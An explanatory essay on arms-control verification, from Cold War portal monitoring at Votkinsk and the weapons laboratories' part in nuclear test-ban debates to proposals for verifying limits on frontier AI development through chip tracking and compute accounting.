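The inspectors stayed outside the plant, so the design depended on checking everything that came out. Light beams across the road and railway measured the outline of each vehicle. Vehicles too small to hold a banned missile could leave without further checks, which reduced delays for the plant. Inspectors measured the larger vehicles, and an X-ray machine called CargoScan was to image a missile's second stage through the railcar's walls. Eight times a year, inspectors could choose a missile at random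 and have its canister opened. If a plant shipped 80 missiles a year and ten were banned, eight random openings would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one.

Twenty-four Americans arrived at Votkinsk and 21 Soviet inspectors arrived at Magna, Utah, on 2 July 1988, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from a history of the American inspection agency. Each side could keep up to 30 people on site around the clock for up to 13 years. The Magna plant had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, an American missile that the treaty banned, and the United States offered it to make the monitoring reciprocal.

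The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the American post at Votkinsk had 28 television cameras and the Soviet post at Magna had four. The Americans measured vehicles with an infrared scanner connected to a computer, while the Soviets used a pole with black and white stripes. The Soviet inspectors had an easier job because Magna did not make a permitted missile that looked like a banned one. They only had to check whether a cargo was at least as long and as wide as the Pershing's first stage, which they could do with a tape measure.

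### The dispute over the X-ray scanner

Most of the American equipment was working by June 1989, but the X-ray machine was not. The Soviet side had to approve the machine's technical documents, put up the building, and then approve the equipment and the operating procedures, so it could delay the project at several points. American technicians installed the X-ray source in January 1990 and declared the system ready. In late February Soviet officials objected to the rules for joint operation, the radiation safety procedures and the storage of images on magnetic tape.

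On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. The American commander asked to scan it, but the Soviets refused because they had not accepted the scanner as operational. The railcar stood under constant observation in a building inside the American compound until the evening of 9 March, when plant officials announced that they were moving it out. The commander formally objected, ordered photographs and asked the Soviets to open the canister, which they did. Two more missiles left the same day after only manual checks.

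Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), this was apparently the highest-level complaint yet about the treaty, and the administration seemed to fear that conservative critics would use the case against the next arms agreements. Experts from both sides spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the treaty allowed the machine to measure. By the end of March the machine was scanning railcars, 21 months after the inspectors had arrived.

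The Federation of American Scientists' account comes from the American side, so it is hard to judge from it whether the Soviet objections were sincere. They were at least reasonable for a host to raise, since a stored X-ray image can be studied later for more than a length and a diameter, and the missile contained solid rocket fuel. Lifflander (2015) calls the episode a rare low point in carrying out the treaty. It did limited damage because the inspectors had other methods. Opening the canister showed what was in the first railcar, though they had only outside measurements for the next two missiles.

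The portal could only show what left Votkinsk. If the Soviet Union had assembled SS-20s at a secret plant, the Americans would have had to find it by satellite or other intelligence. The INF inspection right ended in 2001, and START gave the Americans a separate right to stay at Votkinsk until that treaty expired in December 2009. Specialists still consider the method useful. *Portal Monitoring Considerations for Treaty Verification Applications* (2025), by staff from Livermore, Sandia, Y-12 and safeguards bodies in South Korea and Australia, discusses gates with radiation detectors that could register a warhead and its direction of travel.

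### Securing material in Russia

After the Soviet Union broke up, American officials worried more about theft of nuclear material than about Russian cheating. Russia had inherited roughly 600 tonnes of weapons-usable plutonium and uranium outside its warheads, and the Soviet system had protected this material mainly with guards, fences and closed cities. Few plants could have accounted for what they held using measurements.

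Scientists from the American and Russian weapons laboratories first worked together on the joint experiment of 1988. In 1994 the laboratories began a programme to protect, control and account for this material. They used the tools that safeguards inspectors already had: instruments to measure the stock, seals on the containers, computers for the records and radiation detectors at the gates. The United States paid for much of the programme. The work was meant to help the country know its own stock, not to judge, as an IAEA inspection does, whether Russia was keeping an agreement.

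The laboratories also exchanged unclassified warhead work, including research on how explosives age and how to respond to accidents, under a separate agreement that expired in 2005. Some joint work on warhead monitoring continued. Pregenzer and Dreicer describe a test site at St Petersburg with a storage bunker, railcars and a central monitoring station. Russian military specialists tested an automatic inventory system there for stored warheads in April 2005 and one for warheads in transit in June 2007. The partners planned to test the whole chain, from storage through transport to a second store, in March 2009, but the project ended in December 2008.

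The material-security programme lasted longer. In late 2014, after the annexation of Crimea had badly damaged relations, Russian officials told the Americans that they would stop nearly all the remaining joint work. By then many Russian sites had modern detectors and accounting systems. The programme's effect on theft is difficult to measure, because nobody can count the thefts it prevented, and after 2014 American specialists could no longer visit the sites to check whether the equipment was still in use.

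## Deciding who builds the tools and who judges them

The laboratories that built many of the verification instruments also designed the weapons, and a complete test ban would have ended an important part of their work. Governments still asked them whether a ban was verifiable, because few other people knew as much about nuclear explosions. Critics think the laboratories used that position to obstruct a ban, while laboratory staff say their technology made agreements possible. There is good evidence for both views.

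### Teller and the hidden test

Livermore's leaders opposed a ban before anyone had designed a system to verify one. In June 1957 Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller told President Eisenhower that several more years of testing would let them build bombs with almost no fallout. Fallout was the public's main reason for wanting tests to stop, so by their reasoning a ban would have prevented the work needed to nearly eliminate the problem.

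The White House also asked a working group under the physicist Hans Bethe whether a halt to testing was technically feasible, and the group reported that March (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1958). It included members from the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission, the CIA and the president's science advisers. Harold Brown came from the University of California Radiation Laboratory, whose Livermore branch designed hydrogen bombs, and he succeeded Teller as Livermore's director in 1960. All the members endorsed the report.

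Albert Latter's group showed in theory that a large cavity could muffle an explosion, a technique called decoupling, and Teller used this to argue that the Soviet Union could cheat on any complete ban. Bethe had to explain the theory to Soviet scientists in Geneva in late 1959. He did not dispute the physics, but he wrote the next year that the task had embarrassed him because it implied that Americans expected the Soviet Union to cheat on a massive scale. In February 1960 Eisenhower proposed banning underground tests only above seismic magnitude 4.75, which his advisers equated with about 20 kilotons.

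Teller's motives don't determine whether he was right. The Sterling test of 1966 confirmed that cavities muffle explosions, though less than early theory had predicted. Teller's claim was weakest on the engineering, because nobody had shown that a country could secretly dig a cavity big enough for a useful series of tests.

The laboratories disagreed about the 1963 treaty, which left underground tests legal. Teller testified against it, while Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, supported it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, made their support conditional on four safeguards, including a vigorous programme of underground tests and continued support for modern weapons laboratories. The Office of Technology Assessment later found that neither this treaty nor the two that followed had reduced the number of tests.

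### The directors and President Carter

President Carter wanted a complete ban on nuclear testing. In the spring of 1977 Representative Jack Kemp asked the directors of both design laboratories for their views. Their replies are in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Treaties* (1977).

Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, gave a different detection limit for each set of conditions. If the Soviet Union tested in hard rock and did not try to hide its tests, stations abroad could identify explosions of a few kilotons. In rock that absorbed more of the energy, they would miss tests below 10 to 20 kilotons. American-designed stations at chosen sites inside the Soviet Union could probably lower the limit to one or two kilotons in any rock. But by testing in a large cavity or timing a test to coincide with an earthquake, he wrote, a cheat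 could make an occasional explosion of up to tens of kilotons very hard to identify.

Batzel's estimate was more pessimistic than that of the Office of Technology Assessment, which in 1988 put the limit for credible evasion at 10 kilotons. But seismologists had learned a lot in the eleven years between the two estimates.

He also argued that the weapons themselves needed tests. Components deteriorate over a decade or two. In theory a factory could rebuild each weapon exactly as before, but materials go out of production and safety rules change. Designers rely on their experience of tests to judge whether the resulting changes to a weapon are harmless, and he expected skilled people to leave within a few years if tests stopped. The Soviet Union could keep its designers in practice with secret explosions in the kiloton range.

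Harold Agnew, who had succeeded Bradbury at Los Alamos, disagreed about the secret tests. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1978), which campaigned for a ban, he wrote to Kemp that secret tests below 5 or 10 kilotons had relatively little military significance. He also thought that with "ample money", unrestricted materials and adequate non-nuclear testing, the laboratories could maintain the existing weapons for at least ten years. In May 1978 Carter proposed a ban of only five years. Agnew still opposed it, because he thought testing preserved the ability to design weapons, and he wanted deep cuts in Soviet forces first.

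Batzel told the senators that he would comment only on technical issues. But his letter to Kemp had advised the country not to accept further limits until it was clear what other arms control it could get from Moscow. That is a judgement about bargaining, on which a weapons physicist has no special authority.

Wolfgang Panofsky, who directed a physics laboratory at Stanford, answered the reliability argument before the same committee. He said experience had shown that laboratories could check stored weapons without exploding them. If confidence did decline slowly, he thought the effect would be good, because a country planning a surprise attack needs nearly all its weapons to work, while a country deterring one needs only enough to make retaliation likely. The Soviet laboratories would also lose their skills. When the Federation of American Scientists asked Agnew whether closing the Soviet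 weapons laboratory would be valuable, he answered "not much".

Some veterans of the laboratories agreed with Panofsky. Bradbury, who had run Los Alamos for 25 years, told the federation that designers were now only "massaging details" and that there were other ways to check reliability. In August 1978 he, Richard Garwin and Carson Mark, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote to Carter to say so. Michael May opposed a ban even though he had already stepped down as Livermore's director and no longer ran a budget that depended on testing. He argued that a ban would do little to stop other countries getting weapons and would make the performance of American forces less certain.

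The federation also reported that Livermore had apparently told the Joint Chiefs it would resist a ban that the Chiefs were ready to accept. The account is second-hand, from the federation's director after a visit to both laboratories. If it is accurate, the laboratory was trying to change the military's judgement as well as inform it.

Agnew and Batzel met Carter in June 1978, and Agnew later claimed that they had changed the president's mind. The following month Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Paul Warnke, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote to Carter in support of the treaty. In their letter, since declassified and published by the National Security Archive, they called a ban "a central element" of efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. By September the administration had shortened its proposed ban from five years to three, and the talks never produced a treaty.

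The directors were probably one cause among several. Kincade's *Banning nuclear tests* also blames doubts about Senate approval, lobbying by opponents of limits on the military, and a shift in the debate from whether the United States could verify Soviet compliance to whether American weapons would stay reliable. The shift favoured the laboratories because outside seismologists could argue about detection from open recordings, but the evidence on ageing warheads was secret. Batzel offered to show Kemp the detailed history only on a classified basis.

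### Testing in the 1980s

The Reagan administration said some testing would be necessary as long as the United States relied on nuclear weapons. The laboratories supplied much of the technical case. *Seismic verification of underground explosions*, a Livermore paper from the mid-1980s, called a verifiable complete ban "a contradiction in terms", since no technology could give absolute assurance that nobody had set off a very small explosion. The premise is true, but the conclusion follows only if a treaty needs absolute assurance, which no arms control agreement has had.

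Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos, told a House subcommittee in March 1988 that testing was "imperative" for keeping competent designers. Nobody could design a weapon from basic physics or by computer alone, he said, so designers needed tests to calibrate their models. Without tests, for example, he said the laboratories could not have introduced explosives that are much less likely to go off in an accident. He added that policymakers had to weigh the benefits of tighter limits against the technical risks.

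He was less careful about that boundary when he discussed verification. He said the two unratified treaties had failed because nobody could measure Soviet yields accurately enough, which was the administration's position in a political dispute. He worried that an adversary might exploit "a predictable underestimation" of yields, although the known error had made Soviet tests look larger than they were. In the same statement he recommended CORRTEX, his own laboratory's product, as the more accurate method.

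Some laboratory staff disagreed in public. Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, argued in 1987 that the country could maintain its weapons under a test ban by rebuilding them to the original designs, and Livermore's managers sent Congress a rebuttal. *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban* reports that Kidder had calculated that 54 percent of American tests from 1980 to 1984 were below 15 kilotons. If designers could certify a warhead by testing it at a third of its full yield, as the 1988 talk assumed, a 5-kiloton limit would have stopped only about half of the roughly 95 tests in those years. Weapons work could therefore have survived limits far below 150 kilotons.

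### The evidence that they helped

Besides raising objections, the laboratories built technology that arms control relied on. The Vela satellites made the 1963 treaty easier to defend to the Senate, and the IAEA's inspectors could hardly work without instruments from Los Alamos. Roger Hagengruber, the Sandia vice president, told the Los Angeles Times that the 1987 missile treaty came about after Soviet officials toured a Sandia programme and became convinced that verification was possible. He may have overstated Sandia's role, since he was describing his own employer's achievement and Soviet politics had changed a great deal by then. But monitoring the factory gates at Votkinsk required a working design, and Sandia had one ready.

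Laboratory staff also gave evidence that supported the treaties. In 1977 Batzel told the senators that Soviet tests much above 150 kilotons would be detectable if they happened often, and that the verification rules would protect American interests. In February 1987, while the Reagan administration was accusing Moscow of breaking the 150-kiloton limit, Livermore's Milo Nordyke told senators that Soviet tests were consistent with it. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, Batzel wrote to Senator Claiborne Pell the same month, saying a Defense Intelligence Agency review panel had concluded that seismic evidence was the most reliable basis for estimating Soviet yields.

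Both sets of evidence fit a pattern in which the laboratories willingly helped to verify limits that still allowed testing, such as the 150-kiloton cap, but found reasons to doubt verification when the proposed limit was zero. Their measurements were usually sound in both cases. Any bias was mostly in which risks they emphasised and how much certainty they thought a treaty required.

### The bargain of 1995

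In 1992 Congress largely took the decision away from them. A diplomat who worked on testing policy described the law in an interview for ADST, an archive of American diplomats' oral histories. The law imposed a moratorium on testing, then allowed at most 15 more tests, including British ones, and only for safety and reliability. After 30 September 1996, the target date for a complete ban, the United States would test only if another country did. President Clinton extended the moratorium in 1993, and the 15 tests never took place.

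The remaining dispute was over very small explosions. Some Pentagon officials wanted the treaty to allow tests of up to 500 tons. In the summer of 1995, JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the government, studied the question with experienced weapons designers. They concluded that tests too small to start boosting had limited value. Boosting is the stage in which a little fusion fuel greatly increases the yield of a fission bomb, and it begins at a yield of just under a kiloton.

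On 11 August 1995 Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. He said the laboratory directors had assured him they could maintain the weapons without tests if Congress paid for a programme called stockpile stewardship. In this programme, the laboratories take apart and inspect ageing warheads, study their materials, and use experiments and computer models to predict whether they will still work.

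Hecker, who still ran Los Alamos, had told Congress in 1988 what his laboratory would need if testing limits tightened. A two-dimensional simulation of a weapon could take 200 hours on the world's fastest supercomputer, so he wanted machines powerful enough for three dimensions. He wanted better X-ray images of mock weapons as they imploded, and a facility for this, DARHT, was already under construction. He also wanted more research on fusion in small laboratory targets, which would allow some weapons physics to continue under a low limit on tests. Stewardship paid for all of these, including the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore that cost about $3.5 billion, roughly three times the first estimate.

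The Clinton administration promised about $4.5 billion a year for the programme, or $45 billion over ten years. Much of that would have gone on maintaining the weapons anyway, so only part of it was a cost of the ban. Even so, $4.5 billion was about 65 times the Energy Department's 1997 budget for research on detecting other countries' tests.

Agnew had more or less set out the terms for the directors' consent in 1977, when he wrote that ample money would keep the weapons working for ten years. But the directors had little bargaining power by 1995, so it is too simple to say that the government bought their consent. Congress had already stopped the tests, and if the directors had refused, they might have ended up with a ban and a smaller budget. The Cold War had also ended, and the military was no longer ordering new warheads, which were the main reason for testing.

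The bargain suggests that the laboratories cared about more than explosions, because otherwise money for lasers and computers would not have satisfied them. They also wanted to keep their staff, their skills and a reason to exist, and a government could provide these without allowing tests. In the 1970s American negotiators had answered objections about cheating by offering better seismic stations, but these did not help a laboratory director who was worried about losing his designers.

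The directors' support remained conditional. They testified during the Senate's debate on the treaty in October 1999 that stewardship was going well, but they could not promise that it would always replace testing. The Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. The 1995 arrangement also gave the directors lasting influence over the policy. Each year they assess the weapons' condition for the government, and Clinton said he would consider leaving the treaty if his secretaries of defence and energy, advised by the directors, could no longer certify an essential type of weapon.

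### The outside checks

ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, created one check almost by accident when it paid universities to study seismology. By the 1980s, many seismologists who understood the subject and had open data worked outside the weapons laboratories. In *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (1982), Lynn Sykes of Columbia University and Jack Evernden of the US Geological Survey argued that networks of seismic instruments could monitor a total ban even if a country took extreme measures to hide its tests. They were more optimistic about detecting the smallest hidden tests than the Office of Technology Assessment was six years later.

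The Office's 1988 study brought the two camps together. Three congressional committees had asked for it. Its advisory panel of 19 included one current employee from each weapons laboratory, as well as Sykes, Panofsky, a former director of the CIA, and Roland Herbst, who had worked on the theory of decoupling at Livermore in 1959. Four workshops covered detection, identification, evasion and yield. University or independent seismologists chaired all four, and Willard Hannon of Livermore took part in every one. Laboratory staff could object to any claim they thought wrong, but the Office wrote the conclusions and took responsibility for them. Congress closed the Office in 1995 to save money.

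On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations near each country's main test site, something the US government had not managed to do. American and Soviet scientists would run the stations together and publish the data. The Americans began installing the stations in the Soviet Union in July. According to *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban*, a talk from the council's side, they were the first American scientists to work there on arms control verification.

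The Soviet Union was observing a moratorium on nuclear testing until February 1987, so at first the stations had no tests to record. They recorded earthquakes instead, and chemical explosions that Soviet crews set off near the test site to calibrate the instruments. One station, 255 kilometres away, clearly recorded a 10-ton explosion even though waves from a large earthquake south of New Zealand were arriving at the same time. A fully decoupled 1-kiloton test would give a slightly stronger signal, so a station at that distance could probably detect one. Analysts would still have to distinguish the test from a mining blast.

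In the American half of the experiment, a crew set off 10 tons of TNT beneath the Black Rock Desert in Nevada on 29 April 1988, according to the Black Rock Desert wiki's *1988 Nuclear Verification Experiment*. By that October the council and the academy had four stations running at other Soviet sites, from Obninsk near Moscow to Garm in Tajikistan, and a group of American universities was negotiating for 20 more.

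Even with the data, the Office of Technology Assessment found no consensus on how much high-frequency recordings would help to monitor small tests, though seismologists agreed that they would help. Researchers would need recordings from many more regions of the Soviet Union to find out.

The political effect is also hard to measure. On 8 August 1986, weeks after the first station went in, the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to stop paying for tests above 1 kiloton in 1987, provided that the Soviet Union also stopped and accepted American monitoring. The House dropped the measure that autumn when the administration agreed to submit the 1974 and 1976 treaties to the Senate. It passed a similar one in May 1987 by 234 to 187, but the Senate voted against the idea. The stations made it harder to claim that Moscow would never allow monitors. But in February 1986, before the agreement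 existed, the House had voted 268 to 148 to urge Reagan to resume talks on a complete test ban.

The council was not a neutral judge either, since it wanted a test ban as much as Livermore wanted to avoid one. The Soviet government also had its own reasons for welcoming a private group while Washington was refusing to stop testing. The project was useful because anyone could examine the recordings.

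The National Academies have reviewed the ban twice since the treaty opened for signature. The first panel, which reported in 2002, included Panofsky, Garwin, Harold Agnew and the Columbia seismologist Paul Richards, as well as a former director of Sandia and a veteran Livermore designer. It concluded that the United States could keep its weapons safe and reliable without tests, if it paid for the work, and that a country could not be confident of hiding explosions above one or two kilotons. The second panel reached a similar conclusion about reliability in 2012. Both panels could study classified evidence, which university critics could not do in 1978.

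### Who held which role

These disputes mixed up three separate roles: building an instrument, stating how large its errors are, and deciding how much error to accept when verifying a treaty. The table shows who held each one.

| Case | Built the tools | Stated the error | Decided whether it was acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic monitoring of a total ban, 1977–88 | ARPA contractors, universities and Sandia | Livermore, university seismologists and the Office of Technology Assessment | Presidents Carter and Reagan |
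| Seismic estimates of Soviet yields, 1976–90 | The Air Force, with university research | The Air Force centre and its panel, with outside critics | The White House and Senate |
| CORRTEX, 1983–90 | Los Alamos | The State Department, from the laboratory's own trials | The White House and Senate |
| Warhead attribute systems, 1999–2009 | Los Alamos, Sandia and VNIIEF | Mostly the same laboratories | Nobody, since no treaty used them |
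| Neutron counters for safeguards | Los Alamos | Los Alamos and the IAEA | The IAEA |
| Keeping weapons reliable without tests, since 1995 | The three American laboratories | Their directors, with JASON and the National Academies as reviewers | The president and Senate |

Builders were sometimes right about their own instruments. The official error figure for CORRTEX held up, but it became convincing only after people outside Los Alamos checked it. Secrecy made that kind of check almost impossible for warhead verification. Physicists at Princeton and MIT could criticise the laboratories' methods and invent others, but they could not test any of them on a real weapon.

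The laboratories also had the most influence over the final decision when they stated the error. If a director says that a treaty is unverifiable because a network will miss some explosions below a kiloton, he is describing the network and also judging that missing those explosions would matter too much.

The Office of Technology Assessment illustrated the difference with a treaty that confines two countries to opposite banks of a frozen river. Engineers can measure the ice, but how thin it must be to deter a crossing depends on how deep the water is and what there is to gain on the other side. Similarly, a modest chance of detection may be enough to deter a country from cheating if it has little to gain and being caught would have serious consequences.

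Governments weren't consistent about the standard either. The Office found that officials had changed their view of how accurate yield measurements needed to be, apparently according to which monitoring system they favoured at the time. Congress had created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in September 1961, according to Goodby, a former American arms control negotiator. The agency might have held officials to one standard, but by the 1980s it was too weak to do so.

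The Office suggested a way to settle more of these arguments by experience. If the two governments wanted tighter limits, they could first ban tests above 10 kilotons, a limit that existing networks could monitor. At the same time they would build a network inside both countries designed to monitor tests as small as one or two kilotons. After some years seismologists would know how noisy each region was and how well its rock carried seismic waves, and the governments could lower the limit to whatever the network had proved able to monitor. The governments never tried this, and the legal limit stayed at 150 kilotons until the 1996 treaty proposed zero.

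## Checking compliance with an AI agreement

Doubts about verification helped delay limits on nuclear testing for decades, and proposals to limit AI development now face the same doubts. In November 2026, the chief executive of one AI developer, the chief scientist of another and a pair of independent researchers each proposed a way to pace AI, or deliberately slow the development of more capable models under shared rules. Each proposal would limit something different, so inspectors would need a different measurement to check compliance with each one.

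### What the proposed rules would limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes five principles for American legislation, including a mandatory waiting period before a powerful new model may help build its successors. The wait would last 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that a qualified agency could extend it, and that Anthropic now applies its own 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety work.

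To check the wait, an inspector would need to know when training ended, recognise the model wherever it ran, and establish that nobody used it for research on future models during the whole period. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, so AI models are at work all over the company, and the inspector would have to tell the new model from the older ones that were allowed to carry on. The exemption for safety work makes checking harder, because the same model on the same chips could switch between permitted and forbidden work from one minute to the next.

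Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit on the models themselves. Developers would agree on thresholds of capability and not cross them until they had better ways to understand and monitor how AI behaves. He wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

perplexity = e^loss

N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a test text, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures from tests on the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve open mathematics problems the company had been setting.

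With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37 percent. The probability is 40 percent at a loss of 0.91 and 47 percent at 0.76. Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in ability, so a limit would need an accurate test. Pachocki expects further new abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) describes this range as an extrapolation, not the limit he proposes. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

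An inspector would need a shared test text, because each developer now uses its own and the results are not comparable. Perplexity also doesn't capture all of a model's capability, because later stages of training and reasoning at length before answering can make a model much better at tasks without lowering its loss. Pachocki lists these weaknesses and wants to combine perplexity with other measurements, but nobody has yet agreed on which ones.

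In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen (2026) propose limits that would shift developers' compute, the processing work done by AI chips, away from research that makes models more capable. In their example, a company that isn't pacing uses 66 percent of its compute for such research, while a company that is pacing uses 20 percent for it and 51 percent to serve customers. An inspector would have to account for all the company's compute and sort it by purpose. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that limits based on each model's assessed risk would be better if governments applied them well, but that a malicious or incompetent government could do more damage with them than with a compute rule, because risk assessment is subjective.

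All these rules could begin among companies in the United States. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that domestic rules won't be enough, because making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. An American regulator could demand a company's records and punish it for falsifying them, but under an international agreement, a foreign government would have to rely much more on what it could measure.

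### Finding the chips

Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of chips that run for months. Training also requires data and algorithms, but these are files, which are easy to copy and hard to count. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) therefore calls computing power one of the most promising places to check compliance. Governments could control where the chips go or require changes to their design.

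Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four parts. Inspectors must confirm that a developer produced its declared models and outputs in the way it claims, and that these have the properties the agreement requires. They must also account for all the work done in known data centres, and check that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure power use and similar signals. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

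Counting chips starts at the factory, since only a few companies can make the advanced ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to stop the development of superhuman AI. According to a summary in Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, MIRI thinks a halt would require, among other things, tracking shipments from manufacturers and distributors, building location tracking into the hardware, concentrating compute in a few registered data centres, and inspecting any site with a significant number of chips.

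The United States already does some of this, though to limit China's access to chips. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, suppliers need a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. They also need one to ship advanced chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. American buyers are exempt from that requirement if the exporter reports their shipments every month. As written, the rule does not cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States.

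ChinaTalk's estimates show how rough a count from outside can be. In April it estimated that chips rented abroad made up more than a third of China's compute. In November, using a new model, it estimated about a fifth. Some of the change may be real, but a treaty limit could hardly depend on an estimate that changes this much in seven months.

Hidden sites are harder to check. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so 5,000 of them need about 7 megawatts and 760 need about 1 megawatt. Satellites can pick out a new campus that uses hundreds of megawatts, but a building with a 1-megawatt server room looks much like any other from outside. Baker and colleagues limit their plan to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to keep inspectors away from smaller users.

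Verification proposals rely mostly on people to detect violations at undeclared sites. Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept communications and break into computers without the other side's consent. But it is hard for an agency to show its evidence to other countries without exposing how it got it. A whistleblower programme would protect and reward staff who reported a violation through a confidential channel. Building a frontier model in secret would take a large staff, and each person would be a possible source. Interviewers could also question employees separately and look for inconsistencies. Whistleblowing and interviews both depend on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. A state could also punish anyone who talked.

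Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the IAEA's earlier inspection system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. The weapons programmes concerned were abandoned or discovered before they produced a weapon, but Iraq came close. Governments then gave inspectors much stronger powers.

A developer might also spread a large project over many small sites. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that developers will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency, so rules would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Each site would give off a weaker signal, as a nuclear device does when it is fired in a cavity. The physics of rock limits how much a cavity can muffle an explosion, but the limits on splitting up a project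 depend on networking and software, which keep improving. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, found that cloud companies could probably recognise customers who split up their jobs to avoid regulation. Their method relies on what a cloud provider can see, so it would help less against a developer that owned its chips.

### Measuring what the chips did

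Once inspectors know how many chips a company has, they need to know what the chips were doing. Dean and Larsen start with a database in which the company logs the chip-hours, chip type and time of every job. For research, the company would also record the code, the datasets, the person responsible, any AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that the job started. For work on customers' requests, it would also record the model and the account, and keep the text unless the customer's contract forbids it. It would make similar entries for its own use of its models and for the systems that monitor for misuse.

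Companies use several kinds of chip, so the next step is to convert the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. The conversion ratio can change the result. Suppose a company uses older chips for 100,000 hours to serve customers and newer chips for 50,000 hours to do research. If a newer chip counts as two older ones, research takes half the compute. If it counts as three, research takes 60 percent. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their conversion ratios.

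The company then uses AI and human reviewers to classify each job. Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. The category includes experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and running existing models to help with either. They admit that the definition isn't crisp, but they care mainly that a company can't use compute from outside the category to make large gains in capability.

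Their example of the result, for a company that isn't pacing, looks like this:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64 percent |
| Serving customers | 19 percent |
| Serving customers, where the company later trains on the results | 2 percent |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4 percent |
| Other research | 4 percent |
| Idle | 7 percent |

The 2 percent counts towards capabilities because the company's models learn from it, which gives the total of 66 percent.

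The idle share is important because a company could hide work in it. The accounting resembles the balance that a plutonium plant draws up:

unaccounted chip-hours = chips × hours − logged chip-hours − idle chip-hours

A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. If it reports 7 percent of them as idle, that is about 2.4 million chip-hours, enough to run 7,000 chips for the full two weeks. An auditor would have to check the idle figure as carefully as the logs. Mistakes are also harder to correct than in plutonium inspections, because inspectors can remeasure a container of plutonium if they doubt the first result, but nobody can go back and measure an hour of chip time.

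Baker and colleagues suggest an independent check on the total computing a data centre declares. Inspectors would use sensors such as power meters to estimate how much computing had taken place. They would also re-run samples of the declared work on a small set of physically secured chips to see whether the logs were accurate. If the declared jobs added up to less computing than the sensors indicated, something would be missing from the declaration. To set the expected total, inspectors need to predict how efficiently a given job can run on a given cluster and how much power it will draw, which nobody can yet do reliably.

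In Dean and Larsen's plan, the company would publish its figures about every two weeks, and an independent auditor would verify them. The report would include an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as other research, with larger projects more likely to be picked. By the arithmetic Fetter used for warheads, if a tenth of the compute classed as other research had really gone to capabilities research, the sample would very probably include at least one misclassified project. But the auditor would have to recognise it from a description the company may have written.

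Dean and Larsen don't think this basic method could verify a slowdown, because a real limit would give companies strong reasons to get round it. They worry most about computing that is missing from the company's own records and capabilities work that the company classes as something else. Either can happen without anyone deciding to lie, when staff under pressure keep settling borderline cases in the company's favour. They claim that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under such pressure.

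If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that declared 20 percent for capabilities research might be using 26 percent, or 1.3 times as much. Washington claimed the same uncertainty factor for CORRTEX. This accuracy would easily distinguish the paced company in the example from the one at 66 percent, but it couldn't tell whether a company was at 20 percent or 25. CORRTEX's figure at least came from a few trials, while Dean and Larsen's is an estimate for a method that is still a proposal.

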